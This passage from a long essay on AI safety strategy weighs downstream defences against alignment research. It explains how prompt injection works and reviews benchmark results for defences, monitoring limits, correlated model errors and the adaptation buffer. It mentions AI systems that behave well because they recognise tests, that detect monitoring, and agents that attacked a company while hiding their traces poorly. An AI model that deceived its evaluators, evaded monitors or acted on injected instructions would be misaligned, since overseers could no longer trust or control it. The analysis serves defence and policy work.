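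Developers are another exception. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project objects that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that little prevents AI companies from using their own latest models immediately. The AI Futures Project also wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Slow adoption by hospitals doesn't protect against risks from AI companies' internal use.

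### The same defences against misalignment

A misaligned AI system can do harm without a criminal being involved. Narayanan and Kapoor think the primary defences against such harm are also downstream of the model, rather than in alignment research.

Narayanan and Kapoor picture a chain in which growing capability gives AI systems power, and power leads to loss of control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, but want to stop AI systems from gaining power. People who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, doubt that anyone can keep such a system from gaining power, so they try to ensure that it has good aims. A power station that can withstand human hackers is also harder for a rogue AI agent to break into, and a rule that payments need two signatures also covers payments proposed by an AI.

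Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations will not trust an AI system with important work until it has proved itself in small matters. A robot that steals paperclips when told to fetch them "as quickly as possible" will not get a more important job. This argument holds for a system that takes commands too literally, but it is much weaker for one that behaves well because it recognises the small matters as tests. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem, to which developers can respond by examining the model's internals and using other AI systems to detect it. But most of that is research on models, and some of it requires access to frontier models, so their answer to deception needs some of the work that they rank second.

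The AI Futures Project agrees that safeguards outside the model are valuable while AI is close to human ability, because they give people time to find something better, but it expects them to fail later. It draws a comparison with James Mickens's joke about computer security, in which a good password will probably do unless the adversary is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, in which case nothing will help. Intelligence services that face adversaries that capable also worry about whether their own staff are loyal, and the AI Futures Project thinks people will have to ask the equivalent question about highly capable AI. Making sure that the system has no wish to harm anyone is then a better plan than email filtering.

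Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the comparison assumes too large a gap. They doubt that AI acting alone will be much more capable than people who have AI to help them, and they expect defenders to use the same tools as attackers. The Mossad comparison can even support their view, because a state with a competent intelligence service of its own is far from helpless against a foreign one. But the insurance broker and a small hospital lack a state's defences. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer works only if strong defensive AI reaches such organisations before strong offensive AI does, and if no system becomes far more capable than anything available to defenders.

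The main disagreement is over that second condition. The AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, after which present judgements about what AI cannot do would no longer hold. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the automation of AI research to increase gradually. Someone unsure which view is right has reason to fund downstream defences for the near term and some alignment research in case the AI Futures Project is right.

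### Resilience against restriction

Governments can respond to the prospect of dangerous AI capabilities by limiting who can have them. They can restrict chip exports, require a licence to build powerful models or prohibit open-weight releases. Narayanan and Kapoor call these measures nonproliferation, after the treaties on nuclear weapons, and think that, with limited exceptions, such measures make matters worse in the long run.

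Their practical objection is that keeping dangerous capabilities out of circulation will not work for long. Nuclear controls work, to some extent, because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no comparable bottleneck, because the methods are widely known and training costs are falling. In 2026 they estimated that open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. To delay the spread any longer, governments would need ever more intrusive powers over what people may build and publish. A delay of a few months can still be useful. In their reply to Thompson, they say that evaluations before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they describe export controls on chips as a modest measure about which reasonable people can disagree.

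They also think that restriction creates single points of failure, parts whose failure brings down everything that depends on them. If only a few companies may offer powerful models, thousands of products will run on the same ones and be more likely to fail together. In the 2000s, worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. The restriction is itself a single point of failure, because if society relies on attackers not having the model, one theft of its parameters or one discovery that makes training cheap removes the protection everywhere at once. Concentration also leaves outside researchers without the deep access that safety research needs.

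Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience. This includes general measures, such as protecting the free press, and specific ones, such as helping software makers use AI to find flaws in their own products or screening orders for synthetic DNA. They would start with measures that help regardless of what AI turns out to be. They are more cautious about promoting open-weight models, which they say would increase resilience if AI is normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

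The normal-technology case relies a good deal on history. In the 1990s the United States government restricted encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials later undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders benefited because they could run the tools with full access to their own systems. The transition was still rough, and for a time teenagers could bring down major websites.

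The record does not show that wide access is always best. O'Keefe argued in another post of May 2024 that widespread access to a technology can increase risk even when the technology favours defence. This might happen with a tool that finds software flaws, because an attacker needs only the tool, while a defender also needs someone to repair the flaws. A school that runs old software with no security staff may never repair them.

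Thompson raises a different objection. He thinks AI is abnormal because it can create dangers that even its developers did not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such action restricts people before anyone has shown harm, burdens companies for what criminals do with their products, and often bypasses normal lawmaking. They want a high bar for it, especially where resilience could deal with the same risk. This is a reasonable answer for phishing or DNA orders, where people know what to defend. For a danger nobody has identified, only general kinds of resilience are available, and it is much harder to tell whether they would be enough.

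Resilience is also expensive, and the cost is spread across many people. The 2024 essay admits that downstream defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society", while developers keep the profits. The reply to Thompson adds that governments neglect these defences for political reasons. They need legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the American government is bad at, whereas a restriction needs only one order from the executive and affects a few companies. For a foundation with one team to place, this neglect could be a good reason to work on resilience, since few others do. But it could also mean that five people will achieve very little unless the government acts on their recommendations.

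### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed in 2026

On 14 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Narayanan and Kapoor published a long revision of their views on safety. They conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company develops and evaluates a model, a point Korzekwa had made in 2023. They also conceded that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Finally, they admitted that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity, because they had given too little weight to how uneven its abilities are.

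These are substantial concessions. In 2025 they expected market forces to provide enough incentive for safety in many cases, with regulation filling the gaps. In July a leading developer had a scandal despite its strong commercial reasons to avoid one. They had also written that automated tools for finding flaws tend to favour defenders. They now think it plausible that more capable agents will remove that advantage, and they consider the evidence strong enough to call for urgent action.

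They still expect additional investment in safeguards around agents to do more than the same investment in alignment. They believe that known precautions would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that alignment has received by far the most attention and money. More capable agents will need better safeguards than those now available, so they want funding for research, for turning it into tools that companies can use, and for changes in how companies are run. They also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do.

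This claim is explicitly about marginal effort, and it is plausible, but nobody has measured what either investment would achieve. The July attack also supports the claim less clearly than it first appears to. If OpenAI neglected precautions it already knew about, it lacked a reason to use them, and more research on precautions would not have helped. That would be a stronger argument for liability and better management, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want, than for another research team.

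The revision also changes their position on where the work should take place. A developer's own agents may run on a model that no customer has used, so a funder who follows the revised advice could end up paying security engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic. They now disagree with the advocates of alignment partly about what work to do at the frontier, as well as whether to work there.

They see the July attack as evidence for one of their older claims, that dangerous behaviour will develop continuously and give people time to react. The agents were bad at hiding their traces, and the public learned of their behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. This is good news, but the AI Futures Project also expects AI to be controllable at an early stage. Both sides would predict an early, clumsy failure, so the attack doesn't help us decide which of them is right about later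 systems.

### Security engineers who take no position on superintelligence

Many people reach similar practical conclusions without the rest of the theory. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) advises governments to manage misuse by addressing its downstream effects, because sophisticated users can get around a hosted model's safeguards or remove those of an open-weight model. For agents, he recommends assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do, since nobody knows how to secure an agent completely once it reads material from strangers. He mentions superintelligence only in passing, as an extreme version of the malfunctions that already occur when software acts on a model's mistaken output.

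Rescorla's argument doesn't depend on forecasts of how fast AI will spread or whether it will surpass people. He is also more pessimistic about cybersecurity than Narayanan and Kapoor were in 2025. He thinks the situation favours attackers and may do so for some time. If the AI Futures Project is right about self-improving AI, that would badly damage the normal technology view, but it would still make sense for the broker's safety worker to cut off the assistant's access to files it doesn't need.

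Such engineers also sometimes disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the frontier. Many security practitioners blamed the July attack on a negligent failure to take precautions that other industries have taken for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about the negligence but deny that the old methods will be enough for more capable agents. Someone who thinks the problem is already solved will want companies to hire competent staff and will see little need for new research, at the frontier or anywhere else.

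Rescorla gives good reasons to limit what deployed agents can do, but he does not estimate how likely a far worse failure is. A foundation dividing its budget could accept all his recommendations and still not know whether its next team should go to the broker or to the developer.

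## What hardening, monitoring and a mix of providers achieve

How much good the next team could do at firms like the broker depends on how well the available protections work. The safety worker there can harden the assistant, so that fewer attacks succeed and those that do cause less damage. She can also monitor it, step in when something goes wrong, and avoid depending on a single model provider. Researchers have tested hardening fairly thoroughly but have measured monitoring far less, and much of the evidence on mixing providers comes from exam questions and simulated hiring.

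### Why prompt injection works

The broker's assistant sends its model one long piece of text containing the product maker's instructions, the clerk's request and the email that has just arrived. The model splits it into short pieces called tokens and repeatedly predicts the next one. Nothing in this process reliably marks the clerk's request as an order and the email as mere information. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, says "there is only ever 'next token'".

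Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. A language model can't receive instructions and data separately. A product maker can put labels around the email, and a developer can train the model to give those labels weight, but the labels are tokens too. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes detectors, training and labels as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. The agency thinks there may never be a complete fix.

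It suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with real authority that an outsider can trick into using it for him. IT Brief UK reports that the agency's practical advice is to assume that hostile text will reach the model, and to limit which internal systems the model can access and which actions it can trigger. This is close to Rescorla's advice.

A rough formula separates the two ways to help:

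expected damage = number of attacks × share that succeed × damage per success

Training and filters reduce the share of attacks that succeed. Limits on access reduce the damage, even when an attack has completely fooled the model.

### Limiting what a fooled assistant can do

The simplest limit is least privilege. If the assistant can open only the file of the customer whose email it is answering, an attacker who tells it to forward the last ten invoices gets that customer's invoices at most. If it can reply only to the address in that file, the attacker gets nothing unless he controls that address. This works well for narrow jobs, but less well for an assistant that compares policies across customers, because it needs access to many files. Even a tightly restricted assistant can send the right customer the wrong bank details.

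A more ambitious approach separates untrusted text from actions. One model sees only the clerk's request and plans the steps, such as finding the policy number in the email, opening the matching file and drafting a reply. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the email and returns the policy number. A hostile email can cause the second model to return the wrong number, but it can't add a step to the plan, such as forwarding invoices. CaMeL, a much-tested defence, works roughly like this and also tracks where each piece of data came from.

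The separation has a drawback, because many honest emails contain instructions. A customer may ask the broker to send proof of insurance to her landlord. An assistant that never changes its plan because of an email can't send it without further help from the clerk.

Human approval lets a person check a planned action before the system takes it. The clerk has to see the actual recipient and attachment, since a summary written by a manipulated model could be wrong. She also has to pay attention, which is unlikely if she approves hundreds of routine replies a day. Approval therefore suits rare actions that are hard to undo.

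Some products already ask for approval only for certain actions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent AI agents, using public documents and correspondence with developers up to 31 December 2025. Four asked for approval only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying, and three asked before they edited files or ran commands. HubSpot's Breeze agents required approval by default, although agents that started automatically could work without it. Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent from the AI company Perplexity, worked on its own once a user had given it a task.

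Eight of the 30 agents had documented limits on what their tools could do, seven had defences against prompt injection, and nine ran in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems. For another nine, Staufer and colleagues found no documented safeguards against harmful actions. Some of these agents may have had protections that their makers didn't describe, and only four companies gave substantive comments on their entries. But if even half the gaps are real, a team could reduce risk by getting product makers to adopt measures that already exist.

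### What the defences gain and what they cost

Many published comparisons use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office environments. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) reports that it has 97 user tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and general office work. Researchers hide hostile instructions in the material an agent reads, then count how often the agent finishes the user's task and how often it carries out the attacker's.

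*AgentSys* (2026) reports results for GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. With no defence, the agent completed 63.5% of ordinary tasks, and 30.7% of attacks succeeded. CaMeL and another isolating design, IsolateGPT, both reduced successful attacks to 0%, but they also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed by more than half, to below 32%. *AgentSys* proposes a competing defence, so its authors had a reason to point out this loss, but *AutoDojo* (2026) found the same general pattern. Across five models, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall and reduced ordinary usefulness the most on four of them.

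Something much cheaper also helped. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and in the *AgentSys* comparison it reduced successful attacks to 14.7% while ordinary task completion stayed at 63.2%. A firm could therefore stop about half of these attacks for almost nothing, or all of them by giving up most of what it bought the agent to do. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* combines the two considerations in a single risk score:

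risk = attack success rate ÷ share of user tasks completed under attack

On the *AgentSys* figures, sandwiching lowers this score from 0.64 to 0.31. CaMeL and IsolateGPT score zero. An agent that resisted every attack but finished only one task in a hundred would also score zero, so a firm shouldn't choose a defence by this score alone.

These figures also overstate how well the defences work, because the attacks were fixed in advance. A real attacker can see what fails and try something else. *AutoDojo* generated attacks that adapt to each defence, and most defences that had stopped the fixed attacks let a meaningful share of these through. Defences that rely on a language model while the agent is running were generally easier to beat. DRIFT, for instance, has a model judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, which gives the attacker a second model to fool.

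The benchmarks may be too easy. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a simple filter between the agent and its tools achieved perfect security on four public benchmarks, including AgentDojo, with little loss of usefulness. The paper takes this as a reason to build harder tests.

The evidence most awkward for the safety worker comes from *INFUSE* (2026), which tested two system-level controls on five models, with 200 combinations of attack and task in each condition. The controls were a version of CaMeL and Progent, which restricts an agent's privileges. Neither reduced successful attacks by a statistically significant amount. Progent also cut usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with usefulness measurements. A model-level defence did help: Meta-SecAlign, a family of Llama models with extra training against injected instructions, was measurably more secure than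 the Llama models it came from.

*INFUSE* limits its conclusion to its own adaptations of the two controls for agents that work through a shell, the command line of a computer. That may explain much of its result, because a shell is a single tool that can do almost anything, so permission to use it is hard to restrict to narrow uses. In *AutoDojo*'s tests, Progent reduced usefulness by no more than 7 percentage points. The same control can evidently reduce usefulness slightly in one setting and severely in another, so a firm has to test it on its own tasks.

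The results suggest that the best place to defend an agent depends on how general its job is. The broker's assistant needs only a few kinds of action, so the broker can restrict it severely without making it much less useful. A coding agent with a shell needs broad access, so its safety depends much more on how the developer trained the model. If firms move from narrow assistants to general agents, work on the model will become more valuable even to people who care only about systems in use.

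### What operators and developers can see

None of these defences stops every attack, so someone also has to detect the attacks that succeed. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected the views of more than 250 workshop participants and reviewed 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They found general agreement that monitoring is necessary, but no settled methods. Participants said it was often unclear what to measure and how to respond when a monitor found something odd.

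Part of the difficulty is that nobody sees the whole system. A developer that hosts a model can examine the requests and answers passing through its computers, and by comparing thousands of customers it might notice one attacker trying the same trick on many brokers. But it can't tell whether a broker's customer really asked for those ten invoices. The broker can check by phone, but it sees only its own traffic and can't look inside the model. Staufer and colleagues describe the same split on platforms where businesses build their own agents. The platform can't foresee every use, and the business can't inspect the model's underlying behaviour.

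Pooling the logs would help, but Rao and colleagues cite several obstacles. Logs can contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and developers have often promised business customers privacy. Companies have little incentive to report incidents that make them look bad. A firm's own logs can also miss some of its staff's AI use, because employees may use personal AI accounts for work questions.

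The safety worker may not even get good logs of what her own assistant does. Ten of the 30 agents in the Index gave users detailed records of their actions and visible reasoning, and six gave summaries of the reasoning. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, advises firms to monitor an agent independently of its own logs. In *Downwind of the Labs* (Mogull, 2026), he also recommends an off switch that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Users had a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30, but on some business platforms customers could only stop all their agents at once.

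Outsiders see even less. Six of the agents identified themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser, and only seven had published stable identifiers that a website could check. A bank could not reliably count the AI agents among its visitors.

Whoever runs a downloaded copy of an open-weight model can record everything it does, but nobody else can see that activity. The developer doesn't know how many copies are running or what people do with them. If a criminal uses one to write phishing emails, nobody else can detect this until the emails arrive, so monitoring becomes part of downstream defence.

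### Rare harm and false alarms

Even a party with complete logs has a statistical problem. Suppose a developer handles 10 million sessions a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Suppose also that a detector catches 95% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. These numbers are invented, and the error rates would be very good for a task this vague.

There are 100 harmful sessions, of which the detector catches 95. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, which makes about 10,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

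b × s ÷ [b × s + (1 − b) × f]

where b is the share of sessions that are harmful, s is the share of harmful sessions caught, and f is the share of harmless sessions wrongly flagged. Here it comes to 0.94%, or about 1 alarm in 106. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, the developer needs about 105 people working eight-hour days, and almost everything they read will be innocent.

Catching the last 5% of harmful sessions would add only five true alarms. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 1,000 false alarms, and nearly 9% of all alarms would be real. A team working on detectors for very large services should therefore usually try to reduce false alarms first, unless the few missed sessions could be catastrophic.

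The developer could also run a second check on everything the detector flags. If that check keeps 90% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about 86 true and 100 false alarms remain, which a small staff can handle. This assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. If the second check uses a similar model and wrongly flags 30% of the same innocent sessions, 3,000 false alarms remain.

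How much a false alarm matters also depends on the response to it. Closing 10,000 innocent accounts a day would be intolerable, but asking 10,000 users a day to confirm an action would bother one user in a thousand. It might also stop much of the harm without anyone reading a private conversation.

The same detector is easier to manage at the broker. If the assistant handles 2,000 emails a day, the detector raises two false alarms a day, and the safety worker can easily check both. The proportion of real alarms is no higher, since a harmful session occurs about once every 50 days, but she has fewer alarms to check and knows the customers. Spreading the work across many firms uses knowledge that the developer lacks, although each firm needs someone willing to keep checking after weeks without a real alarm.

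Real operators don't know their detectors' error rates this precisely. Rao and colleagues report that correct labels for what happened in use are often late, expensive or unavailable. In the example, the five missed sessions look the same in the developer's records as the millions of harmless ones. The developer can plant test attacks and count how many the detector catches, but this only measures how well it handles attacks someone has already thought of.

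Some harms would not appear as suspicious sessions. A slightly biased answer, for example, may do no visible damage to one person but substantial damage across thousands. A model might also behave well because it detects the monitoring, which Rao and colleagues list as a specific obstacle for security. Monitoring for ordinary attacks suits a team at the broker, or one serving many brokers, but monitoring for deception depends heavily on access to the model, as does research on evaluation awareness.

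Monitoring can also improve the next model. Rao and colleagues recommend comparing results from real use with those from pre-release tests, so that evaluators learn what their tests missed. The broker's two daily alarms could help with this only if someone collects them, and incident databases currently each use their own criteria.

### Splitting work between two providers

Hardening and monitoring can fail at many firms at once if those firms use the same model. Almost all the agents in the Index relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, though nine of the 30 let customers choose among providers. Staufer and colleagues warn that an outage, a price change or a decline in one model's safety could affect many products. They also point out that evaluators have only a handful of models to understand, which helps anyone testing frontier models.

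Suppose each of two providers fails with probability p in a given period, and r is the correlation between their failures. At r = 0 the failures are independent, and at r = 1 the providers always fail together. The probability that both fail is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

The first term is the probability for independent failures, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. The probability that at least one fails is 2p minus this amount. For p = 5%:

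| Arrangement | Both fail, or the only provider fails | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 5% | 5% |
| Two providers, r = 0 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Two providers, r = 0.5 | about 2.6% | about 7.4% |
| Two providers, r = 1 | 5% | 5% |

Using two providers makes it less likely that all the work fails at once, but more likely that at least some of it fails. If each provider handles half the work, an average of 5% of the work fails in every row. Splitting the work helps only if losing all of it at once is more than twice as bad as losing half.

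A failure of half the work often costs less than half as much as a total failure. When half of a country's brokers are out of action, for example, customers can go to the others. Suppose that a total failure costs 100, a failure of half the work costs 25, and each provider has a 5% chance of failing. With one provider, the expected cost is 5. With two providers that each do half the work, it is about 2.6 if their failures are independent and about 3.8 if the correlation between their failures is 0.5. If a failure of half the work cost 50, the expected cost would be 5 in all three cases, so paying for a second provider would not reduce it.

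The result also depends on how a firm connects the two models. If the second takes over when the main model is down, work stops only when both fail, so a backup is useful even if its failures are fairly correlated with the main model's. If every task has to pass through both models, a failure in either one stops the work. A second provider helps an attacker who needs only one way in, because he can try both and use the weaker one. A broker should therefore expect a second model to protect against outages and shared faults, but not to keep intruders out.

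### How similar the models' mistakes are

Nobody knows r for the failures that matter most, but there is good evidence that different language models make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used three datasets in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. The first held 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, from a Hugging Face leaderboard. The second held 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions, from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. In the third, 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job description.

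Two accurate models will agree on many answers because both are right. To remove this effect, the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, the average pair did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, the figures were 42% and 12.7%.

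Models agreed more when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models, so a firm that buys from two brands may get much less variety than it thinks.

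The 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It can't be used as a value for r, which measures whether they tend to fail on the same occasions. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so two models with nothing in common might still agree on them. Results on exam questions don't show whether one hostile email would fool both models. The study makes r = 0 hard to believe, but it can't establish whether the true value is closer to 0.2 or 0.8.

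Kim and colleagues also had leading models mark other models' answers. Each marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. This was often worse for models from the same company. If a developer has its own model check flagged sessions, that model may likewise accept false alarms that it would have raised too.

The researchers then simulated a job market to see how shared errors affect applicants. Each firm used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been unsuitable, so shared errors may not explain the whole 20%. If every firm used the same model for the same job, the same quarter would get all the interviews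 and 75% would get none. Using different models therefore helped a lot, even though their errors were correlated.

### When the shared model is also the better one

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a group of firms can be worse off if they all choose the better tool than if some use a worse one, even if nothing unusual happens to the better tool.

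In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own staff or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its list. When both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the second name on the shared list. If its own staff had ranked the candidates, its first choice would often still be available.

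The argument needs two conditions. Let π and σ be independent rankings of equal accuracy, and let π₁ and π₂ be the true values of the candidates whom π ranks first and second. The first condition is

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, for any level of human accuracy in ranking job candidates, there is a more accurate algorithm that each of two competing firms would be right to adopt whatever the other does. The two would still make better hires overall if both relied on their own staff. The proof requires two conditions. First, when two rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list must still be better on average than the second choice on that list. Second, the firm choosing second must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking.

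Under the theorem, a shared algorithm does no harm if it is accurate enough, because both firms then hire well. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in a different model of a hiring market, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. In Kim and colleagues' simulated markets that used language models, firms did worst when all of them used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when they used the latest models from different companies, which were more correlated than a random selection but also more accurate. Applicants who found jobs, however, got employers they liked better when all firms used one model, because the same people received several offers and could choose.

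The hiring results are an imperfect guide to safety, because the firms in those models compete for candidates and face no attackers. A fraudster who learns how to get past one claims-checking model can use the same method on every insurer that runs it, so variety is more valuable than the hiring results suggest. But choosing a much weaker model for the sake of variety could easily do more harm than good if more attacks also succeed against it.

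If models keep making more similar mistakes as they improve, adding a frontier model from a second developer will provide less and less independence. The broker can get more independence from a check that doesn't use a language model, such as a rule that staff call customers on a number already on file before changing their bank details.

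## Whether frontier work reaches systems in use in time

Work on the next frontier model may eventually give the insurance broker a safer model, or it may show the broker early what attackers will soon be able to do, so that it can prepare. Both take time, and meanwhile the capabilities that make frontier models dangerous are spreading. The case for placing a team at a developer to help people outside it therefore depends on at least one of these benefits usually arriving before the danger does.

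A middle position is to use frontier research as an early warning. Its supporters would study frontier models largely to learn what everyone else has to prepare for, and would put much of the remaining effort into those preparations.

### Preparing for a capability before it spreads

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) develops this position in detail. It distinguishes capability-modifying measures, which change what AI systems can do or who can use them, from adaptive measures, which take the capability and its spread as given and change something else in society to reduce harm. It compares these with climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and adapt to the warming that still occurs. The OECD estimates that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

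Bernardi and colleagues trace harm through five steps. Developers create a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Capability-modifying measures act on the first two steps. Adaptive measures act on the other three, where the researchers call them avoidance, defence and remedy. One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid:

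| Step | Kind of measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Capability-modifying | Train models to refuse requests for help with attacks |
| Spread | Capability-modifying | Release a model gradually, or only through the developer's own computers |
| Dangerous use | Avoidance | Make it easier for countries to trace and prosecute attackers together |
| Initial harm | Defence | Use AI to find and patch flaws in the grid's software |
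| Wider damage | Remedy | Give hospitals backup power and rehearse restarting the grid |

Suppose the attack succeeds and a city loses power. Avoidance and defence have both failed, but a hospital with working generators can still look after its patients. Responsibility is spread across organisations, since the developer trains the model and the hospital installs the generators. Bernardi and colleagues offer such examples to help people think of measures, but they don't say which work best, so a foundation can't tell from their scheme where to put its next team.

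Frontier work matters because people have to know what to prepare for. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and checks whether it worked. Tests of unreleased models can start this cycle early. The American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H, for instance, invested in hardening infrastructure because they expected AI that finds software flaws to become widespread.

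Carrying out the response is usually the slow part. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plainer account of the same framework, describes how road deaths rose with the number of vehicles, then began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. This is encouraging, but the adaptation was slow, as it was with smoking, where governments took decades to act after its effects were widely understood.

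### The adaptation buffer

In April 2025, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time lag between frontier models and widely available ones, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. During this period, people know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare defences.

The buffer closes because a given level of performance gets cheaper to reach. Bernardi and colleagues cite Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), who observed that better training methods and hardware had been lowering this cost for a decade. The best model can cost more than ever to train while many more organisations can afford last year's performance. By one estimate, training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took at least $4.6 million of computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost.

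If costs always fell that fast, a capability that first cost C₀ would come within reach of an organisation with budget B after

t = 2 × log₁₀(C₀ ÷ B) years

For a model that cost $100 million, a rival with $50 million would wait about seven months to train an equivalent, and a group with $1 million would wait four years. The group's wait ends sooner if the rival publishes its model's parameters, because the group can then use that model instead of training its own. The lag for small actors therefore depends heavily on what a few well-funded developers release.

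Toner distinguishes between policies aimed at the frontier, such as limiting how many companies can assemble the huge computing clusters that the best models need, and policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice break into a power grid. Falling costs matter more for the second kind, because the capability remains dangerous when better models appear and keeps getting cheaper. She compares controls on it to nuclear inspections in a world where a bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because the soil contains traces of uranium.

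A rough condition for success is that

time to develop defences + time to install them < capability lag + advance warning

Advance warning here means any time between a reliable forecast of the capability and its first appearance. Toner would increase both terms on the right. She supports briefly delaying the release of open equivalents of frontier models, although, like Narayanan and Kapoor, she thinks indefinite restriction would fail and be oppressive. She also wants better forecasts of particular dangers, using methods such as trials that measure how much a model helps people with biological weapons.

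Her biological example shows how short the buffer can be. In April 2025 she thought it had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. By July 2026, according to the Singapore Consensus by Bengio and colleagues, models surpassed PhD-level experts on some biological and chemical benchmarks, and developers were distributing them with safeguards that users could consistently circumvent. If the benchmarks are any guide, this buffer lasted little more than a year, though a benchmark score does not show that a novice can make a pathogen. The same document still lists worldwide screening of DNA orders as a research priority.

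Toner admits that the strategy might not be enough. She is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil. She also limits the argument to misuse. She is much less hopeful that adaptation would prevent a loss of control, because people have long experience of adapting to tools that criminals can use but none with machines more capable than themselves.

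### How long the lag is

Current estimates of the lag behind the frontier run from a few months to about a year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the overall lag at about four months in May 2026. In July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail by three to twelve months on common benchmarks, depending on the capability.

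These figures are compatible because they measure different things. The lag can be long in one field and very short in another, which an overall figure may not show. A figure for two models on one kind of task depends on which models the testers chose. A trailing model may also look closer on a benchmark than it is if its developer concentrated on the skills that benchmarks measure.

The lag also depends on who is catching up. In June 2026 Anthropic was restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Those models may still have good safeguards, so their arrival differs from the release of an open-weight copy. It takes longer still before the capability can run on a home computer. Toner wrote that it often takes only a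 couple of years before a high-end gaming chip can do what once needed a world-class computing cluster. But criminals can rent more powerful computers, so defenders may not have that long.

Even for one model, the answer can vary with the task. The security specialist Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding software flaws, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) he complains that the press repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. Anthropic says Mythos is better. It also says many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and are worse than Mythos at exploiting them. If Anthropic is right, the lag for finding ordinary flaws was close to zero from the start, and defenders had a head start only against more difficult attacks.

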